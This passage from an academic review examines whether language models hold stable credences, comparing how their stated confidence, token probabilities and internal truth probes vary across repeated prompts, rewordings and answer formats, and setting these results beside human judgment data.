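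In the river example, a fixed θ could explain why reports vary between repeats of one wording. Explaining the additional variation between wordings would also require an account of how the wording affects the reports. A biased starting point is a less obvious candidate here than in the lawyers' case, because none of the four river questions lists examples.

### Whether θ is a credence

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the brain draws samples without representing probabilities or calculating with them. If so, a person whose θ is 0.9 tends to think of successes nine times out of ten, but nothing in her head need have the value 0.9. Similarly, a bent coin may tend to land heads six times out of ten without containing the number 0.6.

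That sounds like a proto-credence, which has no degree until its owner consults it. But the weak form of the storage hypothesis doesn't require a number in the head either. It requires a stable degree, which θ could be. Ramsey could count θ as a causal property of her belief, and Lewis could accept it if it responded to evidence and guided her choices in roughly the right way. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold instead that a credence is a belief that something has a certain probability. On that view, her answer may express a credence, but her tendency to recall successes is not one.

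Norby's stochastic recall is also a kind of sampling, so he and the psychologists agree on much of the process. They disagree about whether the chance of recalling each possibility stays the same across situations. If a woman thinks of rain as readily when she plans a picnic as when she considers a bet, her θ for rain belongs to her and not to the question, and "credence" is a fair name for it. If the chances change with the setting, she has a different θ for each setting. Only her store of remembered possibilities then lasts, and "proto-credence" describes it better. Repeating one question in the same form cannot decide between these views, because the setting hardly changes.

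## How much model confidence moves across repeats, rewordings and answer formats

In some experiments a model's confidence stays within a couple of percentage points, and in others it looks almost random. Both results can be right, because the experimenters changed different things, tested models of very different ability, and used different statistics, some of which exaggerate small movements or hide large ones.

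### Temperature and sampling settings

A repeated prompt can get a new answer because the software running the model picks each token by a weighted lottery. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Keeling and Street give it as

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

where *x*ₖ is the raw score of token *k* and *T* is the temperature. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that already have most of it, and a temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out.

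Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 60% chance of stating a confidence of 80 and a 20% chance each of stating 70 or 90. If each number is a single token, other temperatures give these results:

| Temperature | Chance of 70 | Chance of 80 | Chance of 90 | SD of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 9% | 82% | 9% | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 6.3 points |
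| 2 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 7.3 points |

Two other settings limit which tokens the model can sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. In the example, a top-p value of 0.5 at temperature 1 leaves only "80", so the model would give the same answer every time.

Keeling and Street object that the experimenter therefore partly determines the spread of answers. If a model has a credence, it lies in the trained weights, which are the same in every row of the table. They suggest using temperature 1 and top-p 1, which reproduce the probabilities the model learned. Even then, they see no established reason why the distribution of answers should reveal the credence.

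Researchers can't always follow this advice. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, notes that users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cannot set its temperature. In that case, an outside researcher can measure only the spread that the provider's settings produce. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the settings also affect every word of the reasoning, so they can change its arguments as well as the number it chooses.

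### Repeats of an identical prompt

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* describes an early test of repeats on four models that are now well out of date (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2). The models gave probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society, and for combinations such as "cold and rainy". Each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1. Answers to the same prompt varied most when their average was about 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's do. The larger model in each family varied less than the smaller one.

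Five answers give only a rough estimate of the spread for one event. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. The overall pattern is more reliable because it draws on many events, but the models tested were far less capable than newer ones.

Fezzi tested four newer models on whether phase 3 cancer trials, the large trials that usually precede approval of a drug, would run to completion. Each model read a trial's registry record, without its title or number, and gave a probability. Fezzi repeated the same prompt five more times for 150 of the trials. The median standard deviation was about 2 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less consistent, sometimes jumping from one extreme to the other between runs even though Fezzi had requested a temperature of 0. In the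 main test, it answered either 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials.

The models' training data may have included the outcomes of the cancer trials, since nearly all the trials had ended before the data did. When Fezzi gave the models only a description of each trial, they returned the exact registry number for 43 to 69% of the trials. Some of the steady answers may therefore reflect memorized outcomes rather than confidence about something uncertain. A better test would repeat the prompts for the 43 trials in Fezzi's data whose outcomes the registry first recorded after every published training cutoff.

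*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) measured how much a model's forecasts vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. The model lists the factors that bear on the question and estimates how far each one should shift the odds. The researchers ran this procedure five times per question. The standard deviation of the final probabilities averaged 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 10 points for 94 to 96% of the questions. Asking for a probability without this procedure might give steadier or less steady answers. The procedure can add variation because the list of factors can change from run to run, but it may also reduce variation because errors in weighing separate factors may partly cancel.

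*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports repeatability as a share of variance. A model made three forecasts from the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between responses rather than between repeats. That is a reliability of about 0.96, above Nunnally's 0.95 standard for decisions about individuals, but it doesn't show how many points a single forecast moved between repeats.

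Repeats therefore seem to be a modest source of variation in the better current models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the main problem lies elsewhere. A Dutch book is a set of bets that all look fair by a person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss, so it shows that those probabilities are incoherent. The paper reports many Dutch books in the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Averaging several replies to each question made the forecasts only modestly more coherent. Showing the model the full set of related events at once removed most of the incoherence.

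This means that a researcher can't expect to find coherent credences just by asking the same question more times. There could still be a fixed probability behind the model's answers. In the Bayesian Sampler, every answer is pulled towards 50%, and averaging doesn't remove that pull.

### Rewording the instructions

Xia and colleagues ran the broadest test of rewording. They applied ten methods of measuring confidence to 11 models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four factual datasets. They kept each question the same and varied only the instruction, using ten versions such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation".

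For each question, Xia and colleagues took the standard deviation of the confidence scores across the instructions. They then averaged over questions and subtracted the result from 1:

robustness = 1 − average SD across prompts

A score of 0.95 means an average spread of 5 percentage points. Nine of the ten methods scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on every set of questions. The tenth, SAPLMA, is a probe that reads the model's internal activity at the last token of its answer. It scored between 0.86 and 0.92, an average spread of 8 to 14 points. Token-based confidence, computed from the probability of "True", scored between 0.93 and 0.95.

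Stated confidence did very well, with an average of 0.986, or a spread of only 1.4 points. But the researchers first had the model answer the question, then used a separate prompt to ask how likely that answer was to be correct. Rewording the first prompt usually didn't change the answer, so the second prompt was nearly the same each time. This probably explains most of the steadiness, as Xia and colleagues suggest.

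They also tested seven versions of the second prompt. The score for stated confidence fell to 0.913, an average spread of 8.7 points. This spread reflects changes in answer format as well as wording. Three versions asked for a probability on different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10), two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and the last two had the model choose from 13 phrases running from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain".

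The researchers converted the phrases to numbers, which adds some spread of its own. The strongest phrase, "almost certain", became 95%. A model that answered 100% to all five numerical versions and chose that phrase in the other two would therefore get a standard deviation of about 2.3 points even if its confidence stayed the same. Answers to the numerical versions were also closer to one another than to the converted phrases, so the spread from rewording alone is probably below 8.7 points.

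### What a high average can hide

The robustness score is related to the tolerance ε, the largest gap allowed between confidence scores for the same answer. If all the scores for a question lie within ε of one another, their standard deviation is greatest when half are at each end of the range, where it equals ε/2. A method that meets the tolerance on every question must therefore score at least

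1 − ε/2

A tolerance of 10 points requires a score of at least 0.95. The reworded confidence prompts scored 0.913, so they would fail, and at that score no tolerance below 17.4 points could hold for every question.

A method can reach the required score and still far exceed the tolerance on some questions. Suppose its confidence never moves on 90 questions out of 100 and swings between 0 and 1 on the other 10. The average standard deviation is 0.05 and the score is 0.95, which appears to meet a tolerance of 10 points.

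Xia and colleagues found swings of this size. They asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters to name the element with the symbol Ti. It gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. The question wrongly gives titanium's atomic number, 22, as its atomic weight, which may have contributed to the swing. On another question, whose answer was "the anode", a smaller Qwen model stated a confidence of 0.95 all ten times while its token-based confidence jumped between 0 and 1. The researchers chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such swings happen but not how often.

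The score also leaves out prompts that changed the model's answer, which made up 12% to 36% of prompts, depending on the question set. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found changes of answer when it gave 13 models paraphrased questions on facts and mathematics. Models switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of questions, or slightly more.

Leaving these prompts out makes sense for testing a confidence score for a given answer, but less sense for finding a credence in a proposition. Suppose a model answers "Fincher" under seven instructions and "Tarantino" under the other three, each time with 90% confidence. Its robustness score on this question would be a perfect 1. But when it is 90% confident in Tarantino, it can coherently give Fincher at most 10%, so its confidence that Fincher directed the film has a standard deviation of at least 37 points.

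### Rewording the confidence question in newer models

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. They kept each model's original answer fixed and changed only the confidence question. They first asked for the probability that the answer was true. In one new prompt, they asked for the probability that it was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. In another, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted that from 1.

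| Model | New prompt | Average change | Changed by 20 points or more | Crossed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 8.4 points | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed question | 4.3 points | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 5.3 points | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed question | 6.6 points | 7.1% | 6.1% |

The changes behind these averages were far from normally distributed. Four of DeepSeek's 99 answers moved 20 points or more from their original scores. With an average change of 4.3 points, a normal distribution would put fewer than one answer in a thousand that far away. Most scores must have moved very little while a few moved a lot, so a typical figure for the model is a poor guide to any particular answer. If the changes had been roughly normal, with no uniform shift, the averages would correspond to noise of about 4 to 7 points in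 each answer.

Meyer and colleagues ran DeepSeek's confidence prompts at temperature 0 but couldn't set the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, so Claude's results probably include some variation between repeats. Both models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so a well-informed model would have had middling confidence in few of the answers.

The two instructions in *Look It Up* differed less. One told GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other told them to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 imply noise of about 9 to 10 points in each score. If the standard deviation was 10 points, the noise was about 3.5 to 4 points. The models also answered the questions afresh each time, so some of the noise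 may come from changed answers.

Averages over all questions can be steadier still. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), switching to a percentage scale changed average overconfidence by less than 10 points in four of five models. Individual scores may have moved more, because rises on some questions could cancel falls on others. The models' average stated confidence was also 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, which suggests that many scores were too near the top of the scale to rise much.

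Better models still seem sensitive to rewording. In Xia and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a robustness score of 0.962 when the answer instruction changed, slightly below the average of 0.986 for all the models. Robustness improved only mildly with model size, and the trend differed between methods.

### Changing the answer format

Ghosh and colleagues found the most striking instability when they changed the answer format. Their experiment was pre-registered, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of six datasets, three of factual questions and three of mathematical problems.

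To pass, a model's percentages, verbal labels and answer-or-pass decisions had to rank the questions similarly, with correlations of at least 0.60.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Percentage and verbal label | 0.13 |
| Percentage and answer-or-pass decision | −0.07 |
| Verbal label and answer-or-pass decision | 0.25 |

All three fell far short. The comparison with passing is a little unfair, since a decision with two possible values can't reproduce a fine ranking. But this limit alone doesn't explain a correlation near zero, because a consistent model that passed half the time could still reach about 0.87 if its percentages were all different.

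The low correlation between percentages and labels doesn't show that confidence moved by a large amount, mainly because most of the percentages fell in a narrow range. Of the 15,000 that the models gave, 13,121 were 90 or higher. If a model's settled confidences differed across questions with a standard deviation of only 3 points, independent noise with the same standard deviation in each format would cut the correlation between two formats to 0.50.

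When a model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it still passed 26.8% of the time, even though the scoring rule favors passing only when confidence is below about 67. Either the model based its decision on a confidence at least 23 points lower than the one it stated, or it misapplied the rule. Models this small might well misapply it. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and one version of it used almost exclusively two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea".

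*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found a similar pattern in token-based confidence. It measured the probabilities of a model's possible first words in three formats: a yes-or-no question in Russian, a true-or-false question in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. A model's probabilities could be nearly coherent within one format and still conflict between two phrasings of the same question. Differences between phrasings and formats were the main source of incoherence. Some of the conflict may come from the change of language, since only the true-or-false question was in English.

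Smolin and Wilder got a very different result from the strongest models they tested. Their prompts asked for probabilities as numbers, as ranges and on a rating scale, and for decisions under stated thresholds, costs and betting odds. The models had to judge uncertain cases, such as whether a patient had chronic kidney disease given basic medical data, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

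Smolin and Wilder inferred each model's belief from its answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred belief from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers.

The method fits a separate curve for each kind of decision, so a model that says 60% but always bets as if its confidence were 40% can still be predictable. In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder fitted one curve to two ways of posing a decision, such as a threshold and a bet, and applied it to a third. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, explaining roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. This is good evidence that these models' answers in different formats share a common scale.

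Model ability is the most likely reason these results differ from those of Ghosh and colleagues, because Smolin and Wilder saw a steep gradient among models answering the same prompts. But the type of question may matter too. Uncertain cases leave room for confidence to differ, so a shared ranking can show up in the statistics, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' models called almost everything at least 90% likely. Giving small models the uncertain cases, or strong models the factual questions in all three formats, would help separate the two explanations.

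The gap between Xia and colleagues' high scores and the low correlations comes more from how the two measures are calculated. Both groups studied models that tended to state high confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 61 points on average. Confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale have a small standard deviation across prompts, which raises the robustness score, but they also have little real variation across questions, which lowers a correlation. One model could therefore score high on Xia and colleagues' test and fail Ghosh and colleagues' test on the same data.

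A very steady score can also come from a method that gives nearly every answer the same confidence, so Xia and colleagues measured content sensitivity as well.

### Comparison with people's judgments

A fair comparison between models and people should measure how much confidence moves in each under the same kind of change. The figures below are approximate standard deviations in percentage points, except in the last row.

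| What changed | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, on uncertain outcomes | Median about 2 (Fezzi); mean about 4 (*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*) | Median at most 10; 17 to 26 when answers average 50% (Sundh and colleagues) |
| Wording of the confidence question | About 4 to 7 (Meyer and colleagues) | No close match |
| Wording and answer scale | 8.7 (Xia and colleagues) | 13 to 17 (de Bresser) |
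| Answer format | Correlations of −0.07 to 0.25 (Ghosh and colleagues) | High correlations across numerical and rating scales (*Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments*) |

When questions are repeated, the better current models look steadier than people. Some of this advantage is artificial, because Fezzi set Gemini's temperature to 0, which has no equivalent for students. The models and the people also answered different questions. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* has the experiment closest to Sundh and colleagues' weather questions, but it tested much older models than Fezzi did.

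For rewordings, the closest human figure comes from de Bresser's two surveys, which changed both the wording and the scale, as Xia and colleagues did. People look less steady in this comparison because the surveys were a week apart and had different preceding questions, and because people's answers include ordinary random noise, which Xia and colleagues had switched off for the models. But de Bresser's noise figure also makes people look steadier, because it leaves out uniform shifts between the surveys, which the figure for models includes.

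The average level of confidence matters even more, because the fitted standard deviation for Sundh and colleagues' participants was only 7 to 9 points when their answers averaged 90%. Models that state very high confidence should be held to that standard rather than to the 17 to 26 points that people show near the middle of the scale. A spread of 8.7 points across reworded confidence questions is then about as large as a person's, and random noise doesn't explain the model's spread.

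Models have looked least like people when the answer format changes. Whitcomb and colleagues found that people were reliable whether they gave numbers, odds or pie diagrams, and *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* reports high correlations between a percentage scale and two rating scales. The small models Ghosh and colleagues tested were far less consistent. But neither human experiment included a choice to answer or pass, and the participants' judgments may not have clustered near the top of the scale. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a current frontier model might do as well as people, though they didn't calculate the correlations between pairs of formats needed for a direct comparison.

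Nearly all these tests of models used propositions with checkable answers, such as a fact, a diagnosis or the result of a trial. None measured a model's confidence in a disputed moral or political claim. Freeder and colleagues found that voters' opinions were least stable when they knew least. If models are similar, the stability of their confidence about well-documented facts would be a poor guide to its stability on questions about which they have learned little.

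## Tests beyond steadiness, including response to content and internal states

A program that rates every statement 90% likely to be true is perfectly steady, and it is perfectly calibrated if nine in ten of those statements are true, but it doesn't believe anything. To distinguish a credence from a habit of answering, a researcher also has to check whether the model's confidence changes when it should, and what inside the model produces it.

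### Methods that ignore the answer

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show how much the usual tests miss. They generated 100,000 imaginary questions, gave each one a chance *q*, anywhere from 0 to 1, that an answer to it would be right, and drew ten answers per question. Four artificial methods then assigned confidence to the answers:

- The perfect method gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.
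- The question-only method, which they call "constant", gives *q* to every answer to a question.
- The average-only method, which they call "prior", gives 0.5 to everything.
- The random method gives 1 with probability *q* and otherwise 0, without regard to the answer.

| Method | Calibration error | Ranking | Stability | Content sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
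| Question-only | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average-only | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Ranking is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of scores across answers with the same meaning. Content sensitivity is how much further apart scores are when answers differ in meaning than when they share the same meaning.

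The average-only method is perfectly calibrated and perfectly stable, but it is easy to detect because it ranks answers poorly. The question-only method is harder to detect. It ranks right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time without using the answers themselves, because right answers come mostly from easy questions. If *q* is 0.8 for the question of who directed *Fight Club*, this method gives 80% to Fincher and 80% to Tarantino. Those numbers may be a good guide to how hard the question is, but they can't be coherent credences in two competing answers because they add up to more than 100%.

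### Response to a change of meaning

Xia and colleagues then measured content sensitivity in real models. They sampled ten answers to each question, had GPT-4o group them by meaning, and compared the largest group with the smallest:

content sensitivity = average of |gap between the groups − gap within the largest group|

Each gap is the average absolute difference between two confidence scores. The ranges below cover the four sets of questions.

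| Method | Stability | Content sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Token-based confidence, P(True) | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| SAPLMA, a probe at the end of the answer | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| P(IK), a probe at the end of the question | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Seven of the ten methods never scored above 0.08. P(IK) must score zero because it uses the model's internal state before there is an answer. Stated confidence also hardly depends on the answer, even though the model already has the answer when it states its confidence.

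A low sensitivity score isn't always a fault, because two wrong answers may both deserve 5%, and a model may properly give 50% to each of two candidates. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer are more informative. For these pairs, the sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and that of SAPLMA from 0.17 to 0.27, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.084 to 0.089.

A high content sensitivity score isn't always good, either. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so noise alone produces a positive score, which is how the random method reached 0.18. A model can also score high when it is more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one. When Xia and colleagues asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, it gave different answers. It stated a confidence of 1 in "convex" and 0 in the correct answer, "concave",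 and its content sensitivity on that question was 1, the maximum.

These results suggest comparing the spread in a model's confidence across wordings with how much its confidence changes when the proposition changes. Suppose one model's confidence that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper averages 75%, with a spread of 11 points across wordings. Its confidence that the Danube is longer than the Nile averages 20%, a difference of 55 points, or five times the spread. A second model has a spread of only 2 points but gives 75% to the first claim and 74% to the second. The first model has a stronger claim to a credence about the Danube, even though it is much less steady.

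By this standard, stated confidence looks poor in the models Xia and colleagues tested. Changing the answer's meaning moved it about 6 points more than changing the answer's phrasing did, while rewording the confidence question and changing its scale produced a standard deviation of 8.7 points. P(True) looks better. The effect of meaning was about 23 points and the spread across prompts was 5 to 7 points, though those prompts reworded only the instruction for answering.

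### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a fuller set of four requirements for counting a model's internal state, together with a method of decoding it, as a belief.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed. Degrees of belief must do well on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their real confidence. Coherence requires the degrees to obey the rules of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when a sentence is replaced by another with the same meaning. Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the decoded internal state when it produces its output.

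Coherence bears most directly on stability. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples closely resembles the river questions: "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same degree of belief. But coherence requires more than steadiness. A program that always answers 90% passes the rewording test but fails when asked about a claim and its negation, because the two answers add up to 180%. A program that always answers 50% passes both tests but fails on combinations. It gives 50% to "the Danube is longer and Paris is in France" and 50% to "the Danube is longer and Paris is not in France". These add up to 100%, but they should add up to its confidence that the Danube is longer, which is 50%.

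Uniformity is stability across subjects rather than wordings. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that nobody knows how to decode. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. A deployed model normally has frozen weights and starts each conversation from the same state, so this question arises mainly within a conversation, where the model may learn from the user.

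A credence should respond to relevant evidence. Hofweber and colleagues hold that the more strongly someone believes a proposition, the harder it is for new evidence to change that belief. A model that is only 60% confident about which of two rivers is longer should therefore change its confidence substantially if a user cites a reliable atlas that gives both lengths. If its confidence stays the same whatever evidence the user supplies, that confidence is not a credence, even if it is stable when the question is reworded.

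No single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell chose their SAPLMA probes for accuracy alone. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is also insufficient, because "most Westerners believe this" can follow much the same pattern as "this is true".

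All four standards come in degrees. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief, and people don't meet them perfectly either. The standards therefore set no maximum spread, but they make it reasonable to tolerate more spread in a state that is accurate, responds to content and guides what the model does than in one that is merely steady.

### Stated confidence, answer agreement and probes

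Herrmann and Levinstein wanted researchers to look inside models partly because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. A model can't spend its winnings, so its bets may not reveal what it believes. Smolin and Wilder have since learned a good deal from models' decisions, so a lack of alternatives no longer justifies looking inside. But behaviour alone can't show whether a steadier internal state lies behind a model's unsteady reports.

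When a model processes the same prompt twice, it goes through the same internal states, apart from differences in hardware rounding, until it samples its first token. The variation between repeats comes after that. Rewording the prompt, however, changes the input and may change every state that follows.

Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between stated confidence and either answer agreement or the probes that predict that agreement. When they rescaled the signals separately for each model and question set, the correlation between stated confidence and the probes rose from 0.086 to 0.83. The higher figure is less impressive than it sounds because they attribute it mostly to some sets being harder than others.

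On 842 questions for which all three signals were available, answer agreement was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating likely right answers from likely wrong ones, and the probes came in between. This is compatible with the model having usable information about its own uncertainty but reporting it badly.

It is less clear whether the probes found that information inside the model. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that used only the words in each question, not the model's internal states, and gave more weight to unusual words. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where probing worked did no better than this classifier. The probe may have learned only that certain kinds of question get inconsistent answers.

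The warning applies mainly to the early layers. At its best layer, the probe outperformed the word-based classifier in all 11 tests, though choosing the best of 21 layers inflates its results. On grade-school arithmetic, where the words provide little information, the probe did better in all four tests even at the earliest useful layer.

A larger limitation is that these probes are applied to the question before the model has answered. Like P(IK), they can't show whether the model is more confident in Fincher than in Tarantino. A steady reading would show that the model has a steady estimate of the question's difficulty, or that the question has steady features, and neither is a credence in a particular answer.

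### Whether truth probes survive rewording

Probes that classify whole statements as true or false come closer to what a credence requires, and the problem of revealing words seems smaller for them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers using only the wording of a statement do little better than chance on most of the standard sets of true and false statements. One such classifier, trained on sentences about larger and smaller numbers, scored 0.49 when tested on translations from Spanish. Probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 scored 0.97 on the same task.

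The same paper contains a more worrying result for the river questions. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*", then tested them on sentences with "smaller than". The probes scored 0.07 for a model of 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one of 70 billion. A score of 0.07 means that the probe labelled nearly every sentence incorrectly. The probe that did so well on Spanish had been trained on both forms.

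A failure like this could mean that the model represents truth steadily but the probe detects something else, or that the model's own representation changes with the wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by training a new probe for each altered set of statements. If even a new probe can't distinguish true statements from false ones, the information has probably become harder to find in the model itself.

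One study tested ten models on statements altered by typos, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, negation, and word order like that of Yoda in *Star Wars*. On simple, unaltered statements, probes of a Llama model ranked true statements above false ones at least 96% of the time. Performance got worse as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for questions the model normally answered correctly. Negation barely affected one type of probe, which suggests that the failures with "not" that Herrmann and Levinstein reported earlier came from the trained probes, not the models.

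Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. That may be right for garbled text, but they didn't test natural paraphrases, which they say are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning. A typo can also remove information by making a name unrecognisable. All four river questions are in ordinary English, so we can infer little from these results about how the model's internal state would vary among them.

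Tests with milder changes are more encouraging. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) put phrases such as "To be precise" and "Simply put" in front of right and wrong answers. Phrasing accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the part of the model's internal activity that separated right from wrong. Probes trained on the original answers still ranked right above wrong 92.6% of the time when both the questions and the phrasing were new. However, adding a few words at the front is about the mildest rewording possible. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested somewhat larger changes in medical questions. A change of register, such as from technical to plain language, left the truth signal largely intact, but negation and a switch to a different collection of texts did not.

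A probe that scores almost perfectly on the original questions can also fail on paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes models deliberately trained on wrong answers. A probe for honesty scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, where guessing would give 0.5. These models were unusual, and the near-perfect score may be a sign that the probe had learned the phrasing. Still, a researcher who tested only the original questions would have had no reason to doubt the probe.

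The choice of layer explains some of the disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes in early layers mainly track whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Probes in later layers agree much more across factual tasks. A model's ability may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), the truth signals for affirmative sentences and for sentences in general were more consistent in more capable models. In Haller and colleagues' tests, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost the distinction between true and false fastest under one type of probe.

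*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show a steady internal state behind unsteady reports. The study tested 21 models on true statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India". When the models were first given 100 statements about invented places, drugs or words, they often no longer accepted more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. In the version of the test based on internal states, the median rate of such changes stayed below 8%.

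But the two versions changed different things. In the internal version, Dies and colleagues relabelled the invented statements as true and trained a new probe, but the model processed the same text as before, so its internal states could not have changed. In the other version, the 100 statements were part of the prompt and could have changed those states a great deal. The gap therefore doesn't show that a model's internal state stays steady while its answers change. Adding a page of statements about invented cities is also a relevant change to the prompt, since it may lead the model to treat the conversation as being about fiction.

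### A steady mechanism for stating confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its stated confidence. They had two small models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They picked out wrong answers that a model had rated highly, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where confidence fell sharply. They then traced which components caused the difference between high and low ratings.

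To see whether the result depended on the wording, they repeated the search in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three other confidence questions.

| Confidence question | Top 10 components shared with the original | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7.1 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 8 | 10.6 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 7 | 3.8 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 6 | 3.4 |

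The effect is how far the replacement shifted the model's raw token scores away from high numbers. The model has 612 components of the kinds they ranked, so two random sets of ten would share fewer than one on average. Most of the important components belonged to a group of 36, but even two sets of ten drawn at random from that group would share about three. An overlap of six to eight is therefore good evidence of a shared mechanism, at least in this small model on one set of questions. However, the size of the effect varied about threefold, so a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee the same number.

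The machinery also causally affects the reports. Disabling the most important connections removed 74 to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence in the cases tested. Weakening the signal in the top ten components made stated confidence much better calibrated.

The machinery that produces the model's confidence does not seem to track truth, though. When a model wrongly called Henry Feilden an architect, Zhao and colleagues replaced "architect" with "politician" (correct), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (absurd). Across many such cases, all three kinds of replacement lowered confidence by similar amounts, through largely the same components. The machinery appears to respond to the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It also shares only about three of its top ten components with the machinery for retrieving the fact.

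The mechanism for stating confidence therefore stays the same across wordings here, but that doesn't show whether the model has a settled level of confidence in a particular answer. The result also may not hold for all of a model's confidence reports, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same.

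### What a steady internal signal would show

Suppose researchers did find a signal that stayed nearly the same across all four river questions, differed between the Danube and the Nile, and predicted what the model reported. The natural explanation would be that the signal is a common cause of the reports, and that wording adds noise or bias on the way out. In the simplest version,

report = *a* + *b* × signal + error

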